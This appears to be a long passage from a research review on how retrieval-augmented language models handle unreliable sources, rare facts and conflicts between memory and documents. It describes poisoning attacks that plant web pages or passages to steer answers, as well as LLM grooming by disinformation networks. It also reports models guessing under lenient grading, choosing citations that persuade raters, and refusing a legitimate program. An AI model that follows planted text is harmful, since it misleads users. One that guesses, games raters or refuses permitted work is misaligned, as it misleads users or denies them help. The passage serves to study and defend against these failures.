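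The opposite can happen when the source is poor. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, to cite evidence for its answers. Its answers to TruthfulQA showed that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. All these systems are old, and their scores are little guide to what search achieves now. But if training rewards a model for matching its source, its answers will depend on how the system chooses sources.

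### Two arguments about a general model of the world

General knowledge can help a model spot some false claims. A journal about radio cannot date from 1820, so a model that has learned roughly when radio began can give that year a low probability even if it appears on a page. Researchers often call such connected knowledge a world model. There are two opposed arguments about how looking facts up affects it.

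One argument is that looking facts up makes a good world model affordable sooner:

1. Weights have limited capacity, and facts compete with other knowledge for it.
2. A model that looks facts up stores fewer of them.
3. Training uses the freed capacity for whatever most reduces the remaining loss, including general knowledge of how the world works.
4. A model of a given size can therefore have a more complete and accurate world model.

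Lu and colleagues measured the competition for capacity, and Samuel and colleagues showed that retrieval during training can reduce the number of facts a model stores. The evidence is mixed on whether storing fewer facts improves a model's other abilities. In Samuel and colleagues' experiment, a measure of how well the model represents grammatical links between words rose from 78.1 to 80.2, but accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, fell from 46.0% to 37.5%. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the freed parameters went to features such as syntax. Feldman and colleagues' models had almost the same general ability with masking as without it.

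The opposing argument is that supplying facts removes a reason to build a world model at all:

1. Training builds a world model only to the extent that this lowers the loss.
2. A world model lowers the loss partly by predicting facts from related facts.
3. A document supplies those facts directly, so predicting them saves almost nothing.
4. Training therefore has less reason to build a world model.

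Suppose knowing the history of radio narrows a station's possible founding years from 500 to 50. Without a document, this saves 3.3 bits each time the model predicts such a year. With a document that the model copies at 99% confidence, any knowledge could save at most 0.014 bits. Rare facts may matter as a group. One obscure station's founding year is worth very little, but thousands of such years show when radio spread, and leaving them all out of the loss would remove many chances to learn that pattern.

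This argument is weak for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because no world model predicts them. It is strongest for facts that depend on each other, which Houliston and colleagues found take fewer parameters to store. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction when they explain what belongs in the weights. It is general knowledge that Napoleon had a mother, because everyone has one, but knowing her name helps with very little else.

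A world model also keeps some of its value when a document supplies the facts, because those facts stay in the model's input and later text may depend on them. For example, if the document says a journal was founded in 1950, the model can infer that the journal did not stop printing during the First World War. Predicting such consequences still lowers the loss, as does predicting explanations and stories that no lookup provides.

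Uzunoglu and colleagues provide some evidence for the opposing argument from four artificial tasks. In two of them, simple operations on bits and strings, models given more worked examples in their input came to rely on the examples instead of learning the rule. In the other two, arithmetic and a letter-shifting cipher, extra examples made little difference. Supplying information can therefore keep a model from learning a general rule if using the information is easier. But the largest of these models had only 7.5 million parameters, and learning a rule for bits is far simpler than learning how the world works.

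The paraphrases may explain the drop in LAMBADA scores, which also seems to fit the opposing argument. They supplied every blanked-out word in some form, including ordinary words, so the models had less need to connect distant parts of a passage. When Samuel and colleagues gave the models paraphrases during the test as well, the LAMBADA scores clearly improved.

A related concern is that a fact in a document might contribute less to general reasoning than the same fact in the weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that models tend to apply rules when they generalize from information learned in training, but rely on similarity to examples when they generalize from information in their input. Training on natural language may reverse this tendency, however.

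Both conclusions are inferences that no experiment has tested directly. Researchers could train two large models on the same text, masking arbitrary facts for one and predictable facts for the other, and test both on general questions about the world. If the opposing argument is right, the model trained with predictable facts masked should do worse.

### Grading that rewards guessing

After next-token training, developers adjust models using tests and human ratings, which put other pressures on the weights. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess among 500 possible years scores 0.002 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability p of being right would score p − (1 − p) on average, so guessing would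 score better than "I don't know" only when p was above 50%.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their analysis also applies to models that search, because guessing scores just as well when the search fails. A model trained with masking has fewer facts to fall back on, so its guesses would probably be worse, and a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers would still encourage guessing. A failed lookup could also make it easier for the model to admit ignorance, because a developer could reward it for reporting that the database returned "unknown". Menick and colleagues showed that a system with search, GopherCite, can learn to decline to answer when it is unsure.

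Nakano and colleagues had their model cite references in its answers because human raters can check whether a source supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true. They warn that this encourages the model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly represent the evidence. A rater who checks only the cited page rewards agreement with that page, as does training a model to copy.

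## Unreliable documents about rare subjects

Models need retrieval most for rare subjects, where errors in the retrieved documents are also hardest to catch. A model that copies accurately from a page will repeat the page's mistakes. For a famous poet, it can compare dozens of biographies, and readers who spot a mistake may report it. For a small journal, there may be only one page with few readers, and the model has probably stored too little about the journal to notice a wrong founding year.

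### What a second source is worth

Suppose each page about a journal gives the right founding year with a probability of 0.8. A model that reads one page is right 80% of the time. If it reads five pages whose writers worked independently, the probability that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 ≈ 0.94

Taking the most common answer works even better if the wrong pages all give different years, because the correct year is then the most common when only two of the five pages give it. But if all five pages copied the year from one library catalogue, they are all right or all wrong, and the model's accuracy is back to 80%.

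Retrieving more pages can also make the answer less accurate. If each page is right only 40% of the time and the wrong pages agree with each other, the majority answer from five pages is right only 32% of the time. Pages about popular superstitions can follow this pattern.

Few pages cover a rare fact, and those pages are less likely to be independent. A dozen websites may list a small journal, but perhaps only one person ever looked at its first issue. Counting the independent sources would require knowing where each page got its information, which most pages don't state.

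### Data voids

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines data voids as searches for which the available material is limited, nonexistent or deeply problematic. One of its examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, directory and land-price sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, and boyd judged that anyone who published new pages with the town's name could easily get them onto the first page.

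A void can also appear suddenly. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had linked the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa, and *Newsweek* repeated the claim in a headline that attributed it to far-right media. News coverage soon filled that void, but few reporters will ever write about a minor journal.

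A rare fact is not always in a data void. A company's registration number may appear only in an official register, but that one page is enough. Problems arise when the few pages that exist are poor, which can happen without anyone planning it. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared a search agent's yes-or-no answers to 1,000 health questions with search on and off. Search changed 46 of the answers, often toward accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

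### Errors, old pages, namesakes, filler and lies

Documents mislead for different reasons, and a second source helps with only some of them. It helps most with honest mistakes such as misprints, because writers who work separately rarely make the same mistakes.

Outdated pages were once right, so they often agree with each other. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) presents a collection of web pages that give opposite answers to the same question. Pages on whether Florida panthers are close to extinction disagreed partly because the population had recently grown. If five old pages outnumber one new one, a majority vote picks the old answer, so the date of a page matters more than the number of pages that agree.

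When a rare subject shares its name with something else, a retrieved page may be correct but about the other thing. Wan and colleagues found pages that disagreed about whether coral snakes live in Africa because some described Old World species and others described American ones. Retrieving another page about the wrong species would add to the confusion.

Machine-written filler is often a template filled in from a database, like the town pages for Harrold-Oklaunion. If ten such pages draw on the same record, they count as one source. Language models can also write filler as ordinary prose. A model that hasn't stored a journal's founding year may write a plausible one, and if someone publishes the text, a later search can return that guess as evidence.

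Planted falsehoods are the hardest to outvote because whoever plants them decides how many pages agree.

### The Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. The network's roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project had warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

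Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested whether grooming or a lack of good sources better explains such answers. They asked four chatbots 13 questions in Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support the claim, although about a third of the rest presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports".

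The number of citations varied with the kind of question. Three of the 13 questions concerned claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and these led to none of the citations. Five came from NewsGuard's report and led to 14. The other five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia, and led to the remaining 20. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as false.

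This is good evidence that the network had little effect on well-covered subjects, at least for these chatbots on the one day of the test. It is weaker evidence against deliberate seeding. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim has the best chance with a question that nobody else has answered, so we would expect trouble on the same obscure questions with or without deliberate seeding. An article in Lawfare treats data voids as an opening for disinformation, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids on purpose.

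Newer chatbots still make such mistakes. In July 2026, reporters and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots corrected the claims about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Ordinary search results left the claims unchallenged more often. But NewsGuard had fact-checked every claim, and some concerned major events, so the test doesn't cover subjects that nobody has checked. NPR also describes a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, who found more inaccurate answers where reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones were common.

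### Single invented pages

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs. It put Germain first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, and Google later corrected its answer, according to Gizmodo.

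Germain then invented traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who doesn't exist.

A reporter at *Business Insider* tried to take the hot-dog title with a rival page and failed. Germain suspects that the first page had more support by then, including a BBC article that repeated the claim to explain that it was false. If so, an article correcting a false claim can add to the claim's apparent support.

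These questions had no true answer, so the tests show how easily one page can supply an answer when no other page does. They don't show what happens when an accurate page competes with a false one. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, tested this with an invented brand that had its own website and list of frequently asked questions. A fake investigation on the blogging site Medium gave the brand a different founder and location. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that Gemini, Copilot and three other products relied on the investigation over the official page. This is one company's test of one brand, but many rare subjects have about that much written about them.

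False pages can also gain support that looks independent. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and mentioned it in a few blogs and preprints (papers posted without peer review). The preprints stated that they were made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Several chatbots still suggested the condition to people with sore eyelids after likelier causes had been ruled out, as Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Three researchers in India then cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the models more likely to treat the condition as credible. The journal later retracted the paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Until then, a search could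 find both the preprints and a peer-reviewed article, all based on one person's invention.

### Experiments with planted text

Controlled experiments measure how often planted text makes a system give an answer chosen in advance. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports a 97% success rate on Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question in a store of 2.7 million genuine texts. The store's size gives little protection because the model reads only the few texts that the retriever picks.

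Newer models resist these attacks better, but not reliably. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), a version of the same attack with one planted text per question succeeded 54.7% of the time on four cheaper models and 42.8% on four leading ones. Progress has also been uneven. A different attack worked 52% of the time on GPT-4o, 69% on GPT-5.2 and 40% on GPT-5.5. *DenialRAG* suggests that stronger models may do better partly because they check a passage against facts stored in their weights. If so, the improvement should be smaller for rare facts, few of which are stored there.

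Attack success rates can understate the damage, because planted text may remove the right answer without putting the false one in its place. With five planted passages, a system that answers questions about construction regulations omitted the correct value from about 60% of its answers but gave the planted value in only about a quarter, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026).

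In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted web pages could mislead 13 recent models. They added the pages to real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then checked whether the model recommended the product or service the pages promoted. The pages' success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most effective kind of single page succeeded 14% of the time on average, while three pages that appeared to be independent succeeded 25% of the time.

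*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of retrieving rare facts. They generated four miniature internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, and removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching. When they put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

The true claims appeared in several independent articles, and the models could search without limit. They rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and they stayed confident when they were wrong. The gain from 80% to 94% in the earlier arithmetic requires looking for the other four pages. The study tested only OpenAI models, none newer than GPT-5, and the best models in Chen and colleagues' tests might do much better. But those tests used real products and services, and a model's weights may already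 contain some information about them.

Systems that read many more pages are also vulnerable. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that write long research reports and found that even limited exposure to credible-looking false documents could lead them to a false conclusion. Defenses made this less common but did not stop it.

### What models treat as a sign of reliability

Wan and colleagues gave models two paragraphs from the web that supported opposite answers and recorded which one each model followed. A paragraph's relevance to the question mattered most. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people often take as signs of care, had little effect or made models slightly less likely to follow a paragraph. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are old now. The prompts also left out web addresses and dates and limited the models to the text, which left little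 basis for judging the source itself.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) directly tested how the source of a claim affects a model's answer. The study gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product, each attributed to an invented source. The models' answers generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

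A single repetition could reverse this order. When the same table from the same social media account appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's version. Repetition shifted the probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. When one table instead named two accounts as its sources, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Most of them also seldom chose the option "Can't be answered", although they had no good way to settle the disagreement.

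Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding distinct sources affected their newer search agents, but repeating one source did not. Counting only distinct sources is closer to what a careful reader would do, but it still fails when those sources share an origin, as they did for bixonimania.

Preferring government pages or claims that appear in more sources doesn't help much with a typical rare fact. If the only page about a journal is on a collector's website, there is no government page or second source to compare it with.

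### What the remedies cost

Every way of avoiding bad documents also loses some good ones. To see how much, take 100 rare facts, of which 50 appear on one page, 30 on two and 20 on three. Each page is right 80% of the time, and independent mistakes never agree. A curated store, meaning one limited to trusted sources, covers half the facts and is right about 98% of those. These figures are only for illustration. The table shows how many questions a system would get right, get wrong and leave unanswered:

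| Rule | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first page found | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Use only the curated store | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Require two pages that agree, written independently | 37 | 0 | 63 |
| Require two pages that agree, all copies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The best rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, using the first page scores 60, the curated store 48 and independent agreement 37. If a wrong answer loses three points, which might be reasonable for a drug dose, the scores become 20, 46 and 37.

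Wan and colleagues suggest a curated document store as one remedy. It keeps out most filler and planted pages, but often lacks the obscure subjects that retrieval was supposed to cover. The publishers' restrictions that eliminated 30% of Haas and colleagues' candidate questions shrink the store further. Curators also make mistakes, as *Cureus* did with bixonimania.

Rating a whole site avoids the work of checking each fact on it, but a collector's website or a local history society's site may have no rating. A system that ignores unrated sites loses many of the only pages about rare subjects, while one that accepts them also accepts planted pages. A rating also doesn't show which page on a generally reliable site contains a misprint.

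Making models better at using ratings reduces coverage less. Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition was usually not enough. When they combined a similar instruction with further training of a small model, the effect of repetition fell by 79% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference between sources.

The table shows that requiring sources to agree works well against independent errors but badly against copied ones. It can also resist planted text if most of the retrieved pages are genuine. One method with a mathematical guarantee reduced successful attacks to as little as 1%, with 71% accuracy, according to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026). But combining sources can't help when a fact has only one source, as half of the facts in the example do.

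A model that declines to answer avoids giving false answers but can also withhold true ones. In Ahrefs' test, one model never repeated the fake investigation, but it never used the brand's official page either. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a separate test about installing software. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in their main test, rejected OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, in 8 of 10 cases with no planted pages. Two GPT models made the opposite mistake, accepting invented add-ons in nearly all cases. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore a good result only if the system still answers ordinary questions.

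A model can also give an answer and state how little evidence supports it, which doesn't reduce the number of questions it answers. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Such a warning has to come early. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

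All these remedies work by choosing among existing pages. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages does not close a data void, because new ones can replace them, and that someone has to publish good material instead. Alyukov and colleagues likewise recommend more support for journalism and research on neglected subjects, along with search-engine warnings that chatbots could pass on to users. For the journal's founding year, a scan of the first issue's title page could be enough.

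## When a document contradicts what the model remembers

A false page does less harm if the model remembers the right answer and sticks to it, but models often don't. In May 2024, Google's search engine told users to add glue to pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum thread. Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that the language model that wrote the answer remembered that glue doesn't belong in pizza sauce.

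This is an example of a knowledge conflict. In what follows, a model's memory of a fact means the answer it would give closed-book.

### Why no fixed rule works

For a fact with one correct value, such as a journal's founding year, the memory and the document can each be right or wrong:

| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | They agree | The model should keep its memory |
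| Memory wrong | The model should use the document | Neither has the right answer |

A model's memory and a retrieved document can both be correct and still seem to conflict if they use different names for the same thing. They can also agree on something false, because the model may have learned the mistake from the same page it later retrieves.

If documents are right 80% of the time, a model that always follows them scores 80%, even on famous subjects that it could have answered perfectly from memory. A model that always trusts its memory might score 95% on famous subjects but 20% on obscure ones, where following the documents would have been far more accurate.

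Pham Van and Tran express the problem as a formula. Let π be the share of documents that are right. A rule that takes no account of π has an expected score of

π × (score on right documents) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong documents)

On a graph, this is a straight line. The best possible score for someone who knows π is a curve that never falls below any of these lines, so a fixed rule can match it at some values of π but scores lower wherever a different rule is better.

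GRACE tests this by asking a model the same question several times with different facts from Wikidata in its input. One version has the right facts, and another replaces them with a wrong answer. The model's memory stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the supplied facts. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero.

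None of the 13 existing methods tested did well with both right and wrong supplied information. With a Qwen3.5 model, methods that follow the supplied facts, or let the model choose whether to, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when the answer was wrong. GenRead, which has the model write its own background text, scored −2 with the wrong answer but only 1 with the right facts.

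### How much to believe a document

A better rule accounts for how sure the model is. Suppose a journal could date from any of 500 years. Documents give the right year 80% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other 499 years. The model retrieves a page that gives 1911.

If the model has no view of its own, it starts by giving each year a probability of 1/500. It then compares two explanations for what the page states:

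- The page is right: 1/500 × 0.8 = 0.0016
- The page is wrong: 499/500 × 0.2/499 = 0.0004

The model should therefore believe 1911 with a probability of 0.0016 / 0.0020, or 80%.

Now suppose the model is 95% sure that the year is 1921 and spreads the other 5% evenly over the remaining years. There are three possibilities, which have these relative weights after multiplying each by 499:

- The year is 1911, as the page states: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04
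- The year is 1921, as the model remembers: 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19
- The year is something else: about 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

The model should now believe 1911 at only 0.04 / 0.24, or about 17%, and 1921 at about 79%. In general, if the model has confidence c in its memory and documents are right with probability r, the odds in favor of the document are

r × (1 − c) / ((1 − r) × c)

When a document contradicts a memory, the two are equally likely to be right if the model's confidence in the memory equals the document's reliability. With documents that are right 80% of the time, a model should give up a memory it holds with 70% confidence and keep one it holds with 90% confidence. This works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that memories held with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

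A model that has stored nothing about the fact should be 80% confident in whatever year the page gives. It has no memory of the fact to check the year against, so making it more skeptical in general would lead it to reject true years as often as false ones.

### What related knowledge can catch

Suppose a model has never stored the founding year of a journal about radio, but from general knowledge it assigns 99% probability to the 125 years from 1901 to 2025. Suppose also that a retrieved page has an 80% chance of giving the right year, and that mistakes are spread evenly over 500 years. If the page gives 1820, the model should assign that year a probability of only about 5%. If the page gives 1937, the probability should rise to about 94%, because a mistaken year would probably have fallen outside 1901 to 2025.

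Under these assumptions, about three-quarters of the mistakes fall outside the range, but real mistakes are less evenly spread. A misprint may turn 1911 into 1917, a namesake may be another twentieth-century journal, and someone planting a falsehood can choose a plausible year. If all the mistakes fall within the range, belief in a plausible year returns to about 80%. Related knowledge is much more useful for rejecting absurd errors than believable ones.

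### Edited passages and coherent ones

Early experiments on knowledge conflicts seemed to give conflicting results on whether models follow documents. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. One edited passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

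The experiments used T5 models fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage, and kept only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original text. They then changed the text to support a new answer and measured how often the model still gave the old one, as a share of the times it gave either. On questions from the model's training data, this share rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. It was much lower on questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data.

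Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, pointed out that replacing a name in a passage leaves clues to the original. If a passage about the American capital names London but still mentions the Washington Monument, a model can easily detect the inconsistency. The researchers instead had ChatGPT write new, coherent passages supporting an answer that contradicted the model's memory. They gave eight models, including GPT-4, two such passages about a PopQA question and none supporting the model's original answer. The models kept their original answers only 2% to 16% of the time.

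A passage that agreed with the model's memory changed this considerably. When one passage agreed and one contradicted it, GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. With two contradicting passages and one agreeing, it still kept its answer half the time. Xie and colleagues included wrong memories as well as right ones, so these figures measure how easily text changes a model's answer, not how often the model makes a mistake.

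### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both kinds of mistake by checking which source was right. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the documents, making numbers up to ten times larger or smaller, moving years by up to a century, and changing names slightly, greatly or comically.

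The table shows how often six models chose the wrong source when only one was right:

| Model | Followed a wrong document over a right memory | Kept a wrong memory over a right document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

The models were much more likely to drop a correct memory for a wrong document than to ignore a correct document. This may be partly because the prompt included an instruction to use the retrieved text. In one test, GPT-4 followed documents less often when a looser prompt let it use its own judgment, especially when it was confident.

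Confidence also mattered under the ordinary prompt. Wu and colleagues estimated it from the probability the model gave its closed-book answer. For every 10-point rise in this probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. The models adjusted in the right direction, but less than they should have according to the calculation above. In that calculation, raising confidence from zero to 95% lowers belief in the document by 63 points, or about 6.6 points for each 10. The comparison is rough because most of the study's documents were wrong and the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

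Large alterations were easier to catch. The original document gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while GPT-4o's answer without the document was 20 mg. GPT-4o accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg but rejected ones that gave 3 mg and 300 mg. Those two doses were unlikely enough that it could reject them without having stored the exact one.

Another example involves a rarer fact. When asked where a man named Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o wrongly answered Kharkiv from memory. When given a document that said Sevastopol, another real city, it accepted that answer. But when the document said "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered Simferopol. Apparently it knew enough about place names in general to recognize the joke and infer the original name, but had no grounds for rejecting Sevastopol.

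### Newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by the subject's page views. Each prompt included one false sentence before the question, such as a claim that the wrong person had directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each repeated it 98% of the time.

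In another version, each model first answered without seeing the sentence, and the next message presented the sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. The table shows how often the models then switched to the false answer. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the questions, in which the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

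| Model | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Four of the five models were clearly more likely to change their answer when the subject was obscure. But the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, so many of the answers they changed were already wrong. In a related test, Llama followed the false sentence 83% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 57% of the time when it had been right. Models may change their answers about obscure subjects more often simply because they have appropriately lower confidence in them.

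Popularity may matter less for other kinds of fact. The keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's popularity predicts a model's resistance to a contradicting document less well than how much the fact changes or is disputed. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a proxy for change. Most of the PopQA questions in that sample concern films, books and other works, whose directors and authors don't change.

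A convincing document can also override a model's memory of well-known facts. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on advanced questions about psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Another model then wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer.

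The models gave the document's answer in most cases, though less often on FaithEval, an older test whose documents are more obviously false. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict to the user. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss the warning. Models that flagged the conflict in their answers were much more likely to keep the right answer, though Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes flagged it and still followed the document.

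### Prior dominance

Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, emphasizes the opposite tendency, in which a model's memory overrides the text in front of it. The study first measures how much a correct passage helps. Let S be a model's uncertainty about the right answer, meaning its average log loss per token. The measure, called normalized context utilization, is the share of this uncertainty that the passage removes:

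NCU = (S without the passage − S with the passage) / S without the passage

with results below 0 or above 1 counted as 0 or 1. If the passage raises the average probability from 0.1 to 0.9, S falls from 2.30 to 0.11 and NCU is about 0.95. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, averaged about 0.86 to 0.87, and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.78. The smallest Qwen model used a correct passage about as well as the largest.

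Next, Or replaced the answers in the passages with invented names. The study counted memory as overriding the passage on 35% of questions for the smallest Qwen model, 33% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 42.5% for the largest and 47% for GPT-4o mini. These rates seem to contradict the results of Luo and Jeripity Venkata, but the study appears to count an override whenever the true answer keeps a probability above 5%. A model could therefore give the invented name a probability of 90% and still be counted as overriding the passage.

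Editing the passages also leaves clues like those Xie and colleagues described, and larger models may be better at detecting them. Larger models also store more of the answers in their weights. Without a passage, the true answer passed the 5% threshold for 62% of the questions in GPT-4o mini and 54% in the smallest Qwen model. The study is reasonable evidence that the larger models kept more probability on stored answers when a passage was badly edited, but it provides little evidence about coherent false pages or rare facts that the model hasn't stored.

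### Which error is more common for which subjects

For a given conflict, models are more likely to give up a memory about a rare subject. But they can drop a correct memory only if they have one, so this error can still affect more questions about popular subjects. To see how this works, suppose documents are right 80% of the time and the model remembers 90% of the answers about popular subjects and 20% of those about rare ones. Applying GPT-4o's rates from ClashEval to both groups gives these results per 100 questions:

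| | Popular subjects | Rare subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Model drops a right memory for a wrong document | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Model keeps a wrong memory over a right document | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Memory and document are both wrong | 2.0 | 16.0 |

For popular subjects, the model drops a correct memory for a wrong document far more often than it keeps a wrong memory over a correct document, which is one reason retrieval can lower accuracy on popular questions. For rare subjects, the two errors are about equally common, and both are much less common than cases in which the memory and the document are both wrong. A better way of choosing between them would not help in those cases, unless it led the model to decline to answer.

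The calculation treats a model with no memory of a fact as if it had a wrong memory. That probably overstates how often models ignore correct documents about rare subjects, because a model with only a vague guess is less likely to stick to it. Using the same rates for both groups also understates how readily models drop the few rare facts they remember. If the rate for rare subjects were 95%, as in Jeripity Venkata's test of GPT-5.5, dropped memories would rise from 2.4 to 3.8 per 100 questions.

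A model is most likely to ignore a correct document when it has a confident but wrong memory, such as a common misconception or a well-known fact that has since changed. No study here measures this error separately for rare and popular subjects, and Jeripity Venkata used only false documents.

### How training shifts the balance

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests and good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that when the text a user supplies contradicts what a model remembers, the model's reliance on the text rises at first but then falls as the tuning continues, even though one might expect the tuning to increase it.

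*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes this to training examples that the model can already answer from memory, without reading the supplied text. Training on them strengthens its reliance on memory. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also found that instruction tuning can make models worse at using supplied text. In the paper's 2024 preprint, examples that depended on such text were rare in all three training sets examined.

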